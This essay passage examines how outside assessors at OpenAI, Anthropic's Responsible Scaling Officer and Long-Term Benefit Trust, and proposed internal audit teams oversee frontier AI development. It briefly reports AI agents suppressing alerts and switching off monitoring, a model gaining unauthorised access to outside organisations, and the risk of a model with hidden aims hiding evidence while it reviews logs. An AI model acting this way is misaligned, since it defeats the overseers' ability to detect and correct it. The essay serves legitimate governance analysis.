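Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims build on one another. For example, if OpenAI could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of recorded attempts during internal use would be weak evidence that there were none.

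METR may set its own priorities within the training run and conduct its own experiments. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI on a further assessment of the monitoring system, but they have not settled its scope. Transluce will spend six weeks on site from early December. It intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it should also learn how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models. The second visit would bear more directly on control, because a company can test its models well and still ignore the results.

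Transluce published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The assessors will then report publicly what they requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected their conclusions. This reporting gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse requests, even though Transluce cannot overrule a refusal.

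### How assessors can use what employees tell them

Documents rarely record everything that employees know. An engineer may remember that a monitor failed during a training run, or that colleagues considered a test unreliable and ran it anyway. Apollo can hear such things, but it cannot always publish them. Its agreement works like this, according to thezvi and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026):

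1. Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. They can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list.
2. If an employee tells them something important, they can look for independent evidence, such as a log or a test result, and publish what they find.
3. If they cannot establish it independently, they must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is correct.
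4. If OpenAI declines, they may not publish the information. They can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.
5. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from the report, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a rumour becomes more damaging once an outside assessor repeats it. Having to find supporting evidence might also have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they relied on largely unchecked accusations.

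Apollo relies on the company it is examining to confirm the evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor for two days because it was slowing down a training run, and the logs for those days are missing. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, and OpenAI declines because its lawyers consider the facts uncertain. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused an attestation, but not that someone might have switched off a monitor. Apollo depends more on the company's cooperation when the company's records are weaker.

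The engineer in this example also has to speak to Apollo in the first place. If she is not on the approved list, OpenAI will learn of the contact before she can explain what she knows. She may remember that Korbak lost his job over the way he communicated with METR. She could still use the official channels for raising concerns, but those lead back to the company's own compliance, legal and security staff.

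Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI has the right to request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A public report could describe a released model accurately but omit worse behavior in the internal model that was training its successor.

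The SSC, however, will receive the findings without redactions, which gives it information that the company has not edited. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or directly to the SSC if the usual route fails. Whether this helps depends on how much time the committee's part-time directors have to read a technical report and argue with management about it.

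### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

All three dismissed researchers said that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these discussions after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers have a personal interest in the dispute, but Balesni's account is consistent with the terms that OpenAI later announced.

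Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could use Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. With Slack access, assessors would see which problems staff discussed before anyone wrote a formal report. They would also see a lot of private and commercial information, so access to selected channels might be a workable compromise.

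Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a company should not have the final say over much of an investigation into itself. thezvi thought the projects were worthwhile but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI broke its internal policies. An assessor could learn a lot about how a model behaves without finding out whether a research lead had ignored an instruction from the SAG.

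Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as oversight. Its findings are mainly for the researchers whose training runs it will help improve, although it plans to publish some findings. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's tools could make training safer, but a supplier that helps a team do its work is a poor choice to judge that team.

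OpenAI answered that no standard exists for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The industry has indeed not agreed on a standard, but OpenAI had METR's proposal before the announcement and acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower. Transluce also plans to document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for evaluators published by the AI Evaluator Forum. The lack of an agreed standard helps explain why the terms differ between assessors, but it is a weaker explanation for why they fall short of a promise Altman himself had made.

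Secrecy is a stronger argument for OpenAI's limits on access. Developers fear that assessors could carry valuable information to competitors, and METR also works inside Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave the six researchers access close to that of employees and waived its right to block their reports. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can reduce the risk of leaks. Anthropic has the same kinds of secrets to protect from OpenAI, so its decision suggests that a developer can offer much broader access.

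Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Altman pledged ongoing access, but Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months. Later agreements could change this, but so far OpenAI has not kept the promise in its ordinary meaning.

### The assessors' independence

OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve the people whom Transluce sends. It cannot fire those people, which makes them more independent than Korbak was. But it can decline to invite an organisation back, so an assessor who hopes for deeper access in 2027 has a reason to avoid an unnecessary quarrel in 2026, even if nobody at OpenAI mentions the next contract.

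Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, so it has no fee to lose if it criticises the company. However, OpenAI pays for the computing power and supplies the devices and office space. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI analysis would have cost about $400,000 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Few nonprofits could spend that much on a single week of agents' activity, and an assessor who runs out of computing power has to leave some questions unanswered.

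The assessors can see far more than the public or the evaluators who test a model from outside, but they mostly see what OpenAI has selected and must ask for anything else. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the assessors make the overseer more likely to become informed, while OpenAI keeps some control over what the overseer can learn. Public reporting of refusals gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, but it doesn't help when an assessor does not know that a document exists.

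The terms that Transluce has published do not allow it to stop a training run or a release. It would have to persuade OpenAI's leadership or the SSC to do so. The timing of its reports could therefore matter as much as their findings. If a report reaches the committee after a model has gone on sale, the directors would have to withdraw a product that customers already use, which is much more expensive than delaying a release.

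The records also come from OpenAI, but METR can run its own experiments on the checkpoints from the training run, and Transluce can use some of its own tests. If the records show that a model never tried to deceive its users and an assessor's test shows that it does, the directors will have a reason to distrust the records. But an experiment cannot replace a missing log of what agents did in July, and OpenAI has already found that agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

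## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic admitted METR's researchers on broader terms than OpenAI offered its assessors, and it also has two permanent checks of its own. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is an executive who carries out the company's safety policy. The officer knows the models well but works closely with the people who build them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the ordinary shareholders, elects most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they depend on it for most of what they know about its models.

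### What the officer and the chief executive decide

The RSO's powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. He also reviews major contracts, checks that safety work has enough resources, receives reports of noncompliance, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it.

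The main document he approves is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally. The procedure is as follows:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak arguments. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO review the report and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next.
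4. They send the report, the internal comments and their decision to the board and the trust.
5. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create. Suppose Anthropic's staff think a model could help someone make a weapon. If they argue that their safeguards keep the risk low, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report by themselves. If they argue instead that the risk is high but the marginal risk is low, because a rival already sells a similar model, the trustees get a vote. A chief executive who wants to avoid that vote has reason to prefer the first argument, even if the second is more accurate.

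The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report goes to both for approval, which suggests that either can refuse. But the policy does not protect the officer from dismissal, so a chief executive might get around a refusal by replacing him.

The board and the trust may also see a Risk Report too late to affect a launch, because Anthropic does not tie the reports to releases. A model that goes on sale just after one report might not appear in another for up to six months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, but the approval procedure does not mention these analyses. The main safeguard for most launches is therefore the RSO's own power to approve them.

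### How staff report a breach

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to him, and a board member can receive complaints about the RSO himself. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and is told promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

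In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might breach the policy (Anthropic, 2026). This helps employees who are unsure of the rules and do not want to accuse anyone. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, however, and the three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs over a dispute about confidential information.

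### An officer who also leads research

Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, when a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy put "a new face in charge of enforcement" (AI Productivity, *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*). Kaplan seems to have kept the post after the policy's 2026 rewrite. In his April commentary on the new version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances, where the policy lists the RSO.

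Kaplan is a physicist known for research on how models improve with more data and computing power. He is part of Anthropic's technical leadership, so as Responsible Scaling Officer he checks models produced by research he helps direct.

The best argument for combining the roles is that the officer has to make hard judgements. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate enough AI research to cross a threshold in the policy. The company concluded that it could not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Kaplan could question the researchers' reasoning himself, whereas a lawyer or a career risk manager would have had to ask for their opinion and, in effect, adopt it.

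As a co-founder, he is also harder to sideline than a hired compliance officer, and researchers may accept a refusal from him more readily because they respect his scientific judgement. OpenAI's outside directors had neither advantage in 2023.

The argument against this arrangement is that Kaplan has a stake in his own decisions. If he refuses to approve a model, he delays a programme he helped plan. He also has a great deal of money in the company. At the end of September 2026 he held about 242 million shares, including certain stock options, and McCandlish held about 243 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic applies a much stricter standard to outsiders. Nobody who reviews a Risk Report for another organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family or romantic relationship with anyone who works there, so Kaplan's shares would disqualify him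 from reviewing the reports he approves.

The officer can also propose changes to the rules he must follow. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that the risk had been minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company explained that rushing made the tests worse. This is plausible, but outsiders find it harder to trust such an explanation when the people who missed a deadline also help set the next one.

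The RSO needs expertise, which is a good reason to appoint a scientist, but it does not have to be the scientist who leads the research. Anthropic could appoint a senior researcher who has no projects of their own and no shares, and Kaplan could still advise them. Kaplan's standing is harder to replace than his expertise, because a newcomer would lack a co-founder's security and would need a board willing to protect them from the chief executive.

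### How the trust elects the board

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 so that people without a financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the company's five classes of stock is for sale to the public. The table summarises the arrangement set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

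| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
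| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trust exercises its power in several steps:

1. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. In January 2026, for example, the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, as Anthropic (2026) announced.
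2. The trustees vote the single Class T share to elect their directors. On a board of seven, they would elect at least four.
3. The board oversees the chief executive and can dismiss him. The trust has no direct power to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.
4. If the trustees want a new chief executive and their directors refuse to act, the trustees can replace those directors with others who will.

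This gives the trustees a strong formal position, but Anthropic set up the trust so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected from public investors but much less protected from the people whose work it is meant to oversee.

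OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and on Mowshowitz's reading they would also have a vote. If the directors chosen by the trustees dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, over a dangerous training run, the founders and employees might be able to reverse the decision lawfully, without anyone having to resign. This could be useful if the trustees made a serious mistake, but it would also mean that the trust had the least power when most of the company disagreed with it.

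The trustees also have to know when to act. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can elect directors who understand the research better than they do, though this does not seem to have been a priority, judging by the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but neither man's main career has been in AI research.

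### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of general votes however much of the company they own, and new share sales cannot dilute that percentage. Public investors do not vote on the trust's directors. Anthropic warned investors that their interests might differ from those of the trust, the founders' company and individual co-founders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

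The structure therefore protects safety decisions from shareholders who would prefer a quick profit. It does less to separate the trust from management. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is also a co-founder, the chair of the board, and the chief executive's sister. The trustees can still elect whom they like, but a member of management now formally helps propose the directors who will supervise her and her brother.

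The founders' power will eventually end, once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace them all at one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Until then, the trust shares control with the company's day-to-day managers.

### The end of the pledge to pause

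Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* could stop the company from training or deploying a model. Under the May 2025 version, staff first had to show either that the model was far enough below the dangerous thresholds or that the stronger safeguards were in place. The company could use temporary measures if it could not install the full safeguards at once.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

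Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet match. Both require a judgment about other companies' undisclosed work, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to make it. A later revision clarifies that the company may also choose to pause in any other circumstances.

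Under the current procedure, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the trustees gave advice but could not veto the removal of the company's best-known safety commitment. They could in principle have replaced the directors who approved it, though this would have been an extreme response to a policy change.

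In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises that other people had relied on. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

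Removing the pledge weakens the officer's position. An RSO could once refuse a launch by citing a published company rule. The officer now has to persuade the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefits, while competitors are releasing similar models. But the old rule gave less protection than it seemed to, because the company itself judged whether its staff had shown that a model was far enough below the thresholds. The decision on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic announced two weeks before the change, had already shown how subjective that judgement could be.

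### Outside review of the Risk Reports

In place of the pledge, Anthropic offered more openness. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable, even if it decides to proceed. Outsiders can judge such a decision only if they trust the report. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect everything they do. Outsiders would need a lot of private evidence to check that claim.

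The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any report. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the trust regularly on training, test results and risks. These are probably the trust's most useful everyday powers. Trustees who cannot judge a technical argument can ask for an opinion from someone who can, just as the rulers Weber described used one expert to check another.

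Reviewers receive the report almost in full, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. Unlike Apollo at OpenAI, they do not need the company to confirm their findings. But the board or the trust may approve a report before the review arrives. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished first and may later require this.

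In July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of employees who see the complete report. All staff with regular clearance could previously read it. Now at least 200 people must receive it, and the rest get a slightly redacted version. Anthropic made the change because it was growing quickly and wanted to protect very sensitive details. The drawback is that fewer employees can check the public version against the complete report, and the company relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important.

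The evaluators Amodei promised in September have more access than these reviewers. Someone who reads a finished report can find a weak argument but may not notice a missing test. The six METR researchers at Anthropic have nearly the same access as employees, so they are more likely to see how staff chose the evidence. Anthropic admitted them without waiting for other companies to act, and Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that this was the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development that Anthropic would carry out alone.

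### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic nevertheless slowed its own work twice that year. It halted cybersecurity evaluations from 23 July, after Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. It also paused, for several weeks, some of the riskier environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, and it moved engineers to security work. It disclosed these steps at the end of August. The RSO could have forced such a halt by withholding his approval, or Amodei could have ordered it, but it is unclear which of them acted.

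The second slowdown came soon after the listing. On 30 November Amodei revealed a delay in training in an essay that he presented as the second part of his September call to slow AI development, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives the details:

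- Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.
- It moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January, which gave it six extra weeks.
- It used the time to transfer technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, and to set up computing systems that protect its models better from theft.
- It introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on future models.

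Amodei called the delays costly and said the later training date was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Like OpenAI's pauses, this pause is better evidence of the leaders' priorities than of an effective control function. The chief executive announced it, and reports did not attribute the decision to the RSO, the board or the trust.

The market also made the decision easier. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so Amodei did not have to defend the pause to angry investors. Instead, he was under pressure from AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies, whose criticism Nolan describes as mounting. Earlier in the month, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy because of advances in its models, according to a summary on the Swedish news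 site Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accused the company of racing towards AI that can improve itself.

### The five questions for the officer and the trust

| Question | Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the checker? | The policy requires the post but does not say who fills it | Trustees choose their successors; founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
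| Who funds the function? | The company; the officer oversees whether resources are sufficient | The policy gives it no budget of its own |
| What can it see without permission? | Probably almost everything, since he is also chief science officer | Risk Reports and regular briefings; it can request an outside review |
| Can it stop work? | He can withhold approval for development and deployment | It can reject a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, or replace directors |
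| Who keeps the records? | Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic's own staff, with outside reviewers as a check |

The last row may change, because Anthropic plans to collect central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees and models. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". The RSO or the trust could use these logs to see what happened in a training run without relying on a researcher's summary, and the logs would be much harder than a summary to slant in favor of a launch.

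The benefit would depend on who reads the logs and who judges whether the system works. Anthropic currently judges its own progress on such goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company declared that an automated system for attacking the company's safeguards had met its target early. The August Risk Report includes a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment. If Claude also searches the logs, a model with hidden aims could overlook the evidence against itself, and the trustees would have no independent record that could reveal this.

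## The proposal for internal audit in frontier AI companies

OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees learn most of what they know about the models from staff who answer to management. An internal audit team would work inside the company but answer to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has argued since 2022 that AI developers need such a team. He first proposed it as part of the three lines model, in which internal auditors check both the people who do the work and the risk staff who challenge them.

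### Which teams form each line

Schuett places research leads at a company such as OpenAI in the first line, where they manage the risks of their own projects. The managers of broader research areas come above them, and the chief scientist or chief technology officer has final responsibility. He advises against dividing that responsibility between several executives, because it can leave nobody clearly accountable.

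The second line would consist of a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance staff. Lawyers would belong there if they advise, but in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply. Schuett would generally keep technical safety, ethics and policy teams out of the second line, because they rarely regard risk management as their job. OpenAI, by contrast, relies heavily on its safety staff to challenge the researchers. Schuett's version might be more independent, but lawyers and risk managers would find the technical arguments harder to follow.

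Internal audit is the third line. Large technology companies already have internal auditors, but they have often neglected the risks that AI poses to society, so Schuett would add AI specialists to their teams. Smaller developers would have to create an internal audit team.

The model is meant to close gaps between teams. When a risk cuts across several projects, nobody may be responsible for it, or two teams may each assume the other is handling it. Sometimes a person is clearly responsible but lacks the time or knowledge to do the job. A better organisation chart can fix the first two problems but does little about the third. Schuett admits he has no data on how many AI incidents such gaps have caused. For catastrophic risks, he would rather have two teams duplicate work than leave something uncovered.

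### The argument for auditors who report to the board

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts from the situation of a part-time director, who depends on executives for information that may be biased. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who leads the internal auditors, tells the board how far to trust that report.

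In a 2024 version of the paper, Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities might mislead the board, and suggests what auditors could do about each.

| Why the tests may mislead | What auditors could do |
|---|---|
| The company never tests for a particular capability | Examine how it chooses its tests, and find out through an industry body what other developers test for |
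| Results in the laboratory may not predict behavior in ordinary use | Use early results to predict later ones, and see how accurate the predictions are |
| The people who built the model also test it | Oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations |
| The model may only pretend to behave well | Run experiments to measure how far it can and does deceive |

Auditors could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework, a job that none of OpenAI's new outside assessors has.

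Internal auditors might have established some of the facts in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, though Schuett does not claim they would have changed the outcome. An auditor with access to the records could probably have told the directors within days whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its internal safety review. Sutskever still did not know this two years later.

Schuett also suggests auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer could tell the auditors that her research lead wanted to release a dangerous model, without revealing secrets outside the company or going through the managers she was accusing. The auditors could take her report to the board, but the directors would still have to protect her job.

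### The evidence for internal audit

Schuett cites a survey in which 86% of 51 experts agreed that developers should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. He was lead author of the survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 safety and governance practices.

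The result is less impressive in context, because the respondents approved of nearly every practice. On average, 85% agreed with each one, and internal audit ranked 36th out of 50 by strength of support, while 98% wanted outside audits of models. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised the level of agreement. They did not ask respondents for their reasons or how long an auditor should be allowed to delay a launch. They acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew when choosing whom to survey. The survey still suggests that people in the industry had little objection in principle, since only three of the 51 respondents disagreed and about half worked for AI developers.

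Evidence that internal audit reduces risk comes from other industries. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This is weak evidence, because an audit can reassure managers without making their unit safer. Other studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. Fraud is easier to define than a dangerous training method, so those results may not carry over to AI research.

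### How a developer could set up the team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices. The paper is partly meant to help developers meet a commitment in the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

The proposal assumes that the internal audit team reports to the board. The chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits, and the board or one of its committees approves it. Reporting to the board protects the auditors only if the board also appoints and dismisses the chief audit executive and sets the team's budget. A chief executive who held either power could punish the auditors for an unwelcome report.

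Auditors can examine models, the systems around them, or how people make decisions. Model audits can test, for example, whether safety filters block harmful answers. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, can delay a launch and soon go out of date. System audits cover areas such as access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response, and can use methods from cybersecurity. Governance audits examine who may approve a release and what information reaches the board. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

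Gomez and colleagues think combining all three is most valuable, because good paperwork can hide technical failure. The credit agency Equifax had a risk register and written procedures before its 2017 data breach, but its staff had not fixed known flaws, and attackers used them.

The paper favours a chief audit executive who is a company employee and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Employees know how the company works and can examine confidential material without taking it outside the company, while specialists add skills and credibility. A fully outsourced team would require the company to share much more sensitive material, and a firm that also sells consulting to the developer would have a conflict of interest. Hiring auditors from the company's own technical teams also creates a conflict, which Gomez and colleagues would reduce by making those people wait before auditing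 controls they helped design.

**Access.** Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to the information they need. At an AI developer, this could include a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that general auditors read policies and minutes on the company's ordinary systems, while technical evaluators study weights and test logs in a "clean room", a monitored environment from which they cannot export anything. If the company still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The board should decide what to withhold, because managers could cite security to hide their own mistakes.

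**Frequency.** Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between yearly audits. They propose keeping the yearly cycle for governance and other stable controls, examining the fastest-changing risks more often, and using software to check some systems continuously. After an unexpected incident, auditors could carry out a limited review in six to eight weeks. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from the work the auditors are trying to protect.

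Gomez and colleagues leave the division of work between internal auditors and outside evaluators largely to future research. Schuett wants the two groups to share test results, use the same risk thresholds and combine their reports where possible. Otherwise, directors might read a favourable report on a safety framework without learning that the company had never put parts of it into practice. Some overlap seems likely. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third-party auditors examine risks such as the misuse of models for cyberattacks. One workable division would be for outsiders to test the models and internal auditors to check whether managers acted on the results.

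### An invented audit of models used inside a company

Suppose a developer has a rule that employees may not use a powerful new model until a safety group has approved a written review of it. The board asks its internal auditors whether staff have followed the rule over the past six months.

1. The research division's register lists 40 models in use. The auditor makes her own list from the logs of the servers that run models for employees, and finds 46.
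2. She examines all six unregistered models and chooses 14 of the 40 registered ones at random.
3. For each model, she compares the date of approval with the first time an employee used it.
4. She also checks that employees used the version that the safety group reviewed. To do this, she compares digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a model's files that change if anyone alters them. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar test for released models.
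5. She asks the staff responsible to explain anything that does not match.

| Models in the sample | Number | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 11 | Approval came before use, and the versions match |
| Registered | 1 | Employees used the model for nine days before approval |
| Registered | 2 | Researchers trained the model further after approval |
| Unregistered | 2 | The rule applies, but there was no review |
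| Unregistered | 4 | The research lead says the models are too weak for the rule to apply |

Lenin's literate citizen could do much of this work, which is comparing lists, dates and codes. But someone with technical knowledge must decide whether the four weak models fall outside the rule, and whether the extra training changed the other two enough to require a new review. The auditor brings in an outside specialist, who agrees that the four fall outside the rule. The specialist also finds that one of the retrained models has barely changed, but the other has become much better at breaking into computer systems.

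There are therefore four breaches: one late approval, one model that changed after its review, and two models that nobody reviewed. Two of the breaches are in the random sample of 14 models. At that rate, the 40 registered models would have about six breaches in total, though the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

The auditor writes up the finding with a risk rating, its likely effects and a recommendation that the servers block any model whose fingerprint does not match an approved review. The head of research adds his response, and the report lists who must make the change and by when. The report goes to senior management and the board's audit committee. After the deadline, the auditor tests whether the servers block such models.

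The auditor cannot switch off the unreviewed models herself. If the head of research rejects her recommendation, the directors have to decide whether to overrule him. So an internal auditor has less power to stop work than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, although she may be much better informed.

Her audit also depends on records outside the research division's control. If the company deleted its server logs after 30 days, she could check only about a sixth of the period and might never discover the unregistered models. Gomez and colleagues give a similar example in which staff following the normal deletion rules destroy incident records before investigators can use them. An auditor who finds that records are missing should report this as a separate failure.

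### Friction

Executives and researchers may resent auditors who take up their time and look for flaws in their work. Audits could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found problems with some of the methods, which could have added weeks or months. But he argues that a delay can help the company as well as society. After Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, its parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value.

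The Bard example is weak evidence for internal audit because Alphabet already had an internal audit team. Investors also react much more readily to an embarrassing mistake than to a small chance of catastrophe. A developer that skips an audit may release a dangerous model, suffer no accident and take customers from a slower rival. Schuett's argument that delaying a release benefits society is stronger, but it gives the company less reason to accept the delay.

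### Capture by senior management

Schuett accepts that managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. He proposes adding outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. But management can often choose the outsiders too, as OpenAI chose its assessors. Schuett also argues that outsiders cannot replace internal auditors because they see less of the company and know it less well. They could therefore miss what an audit team influenced by management had left out.

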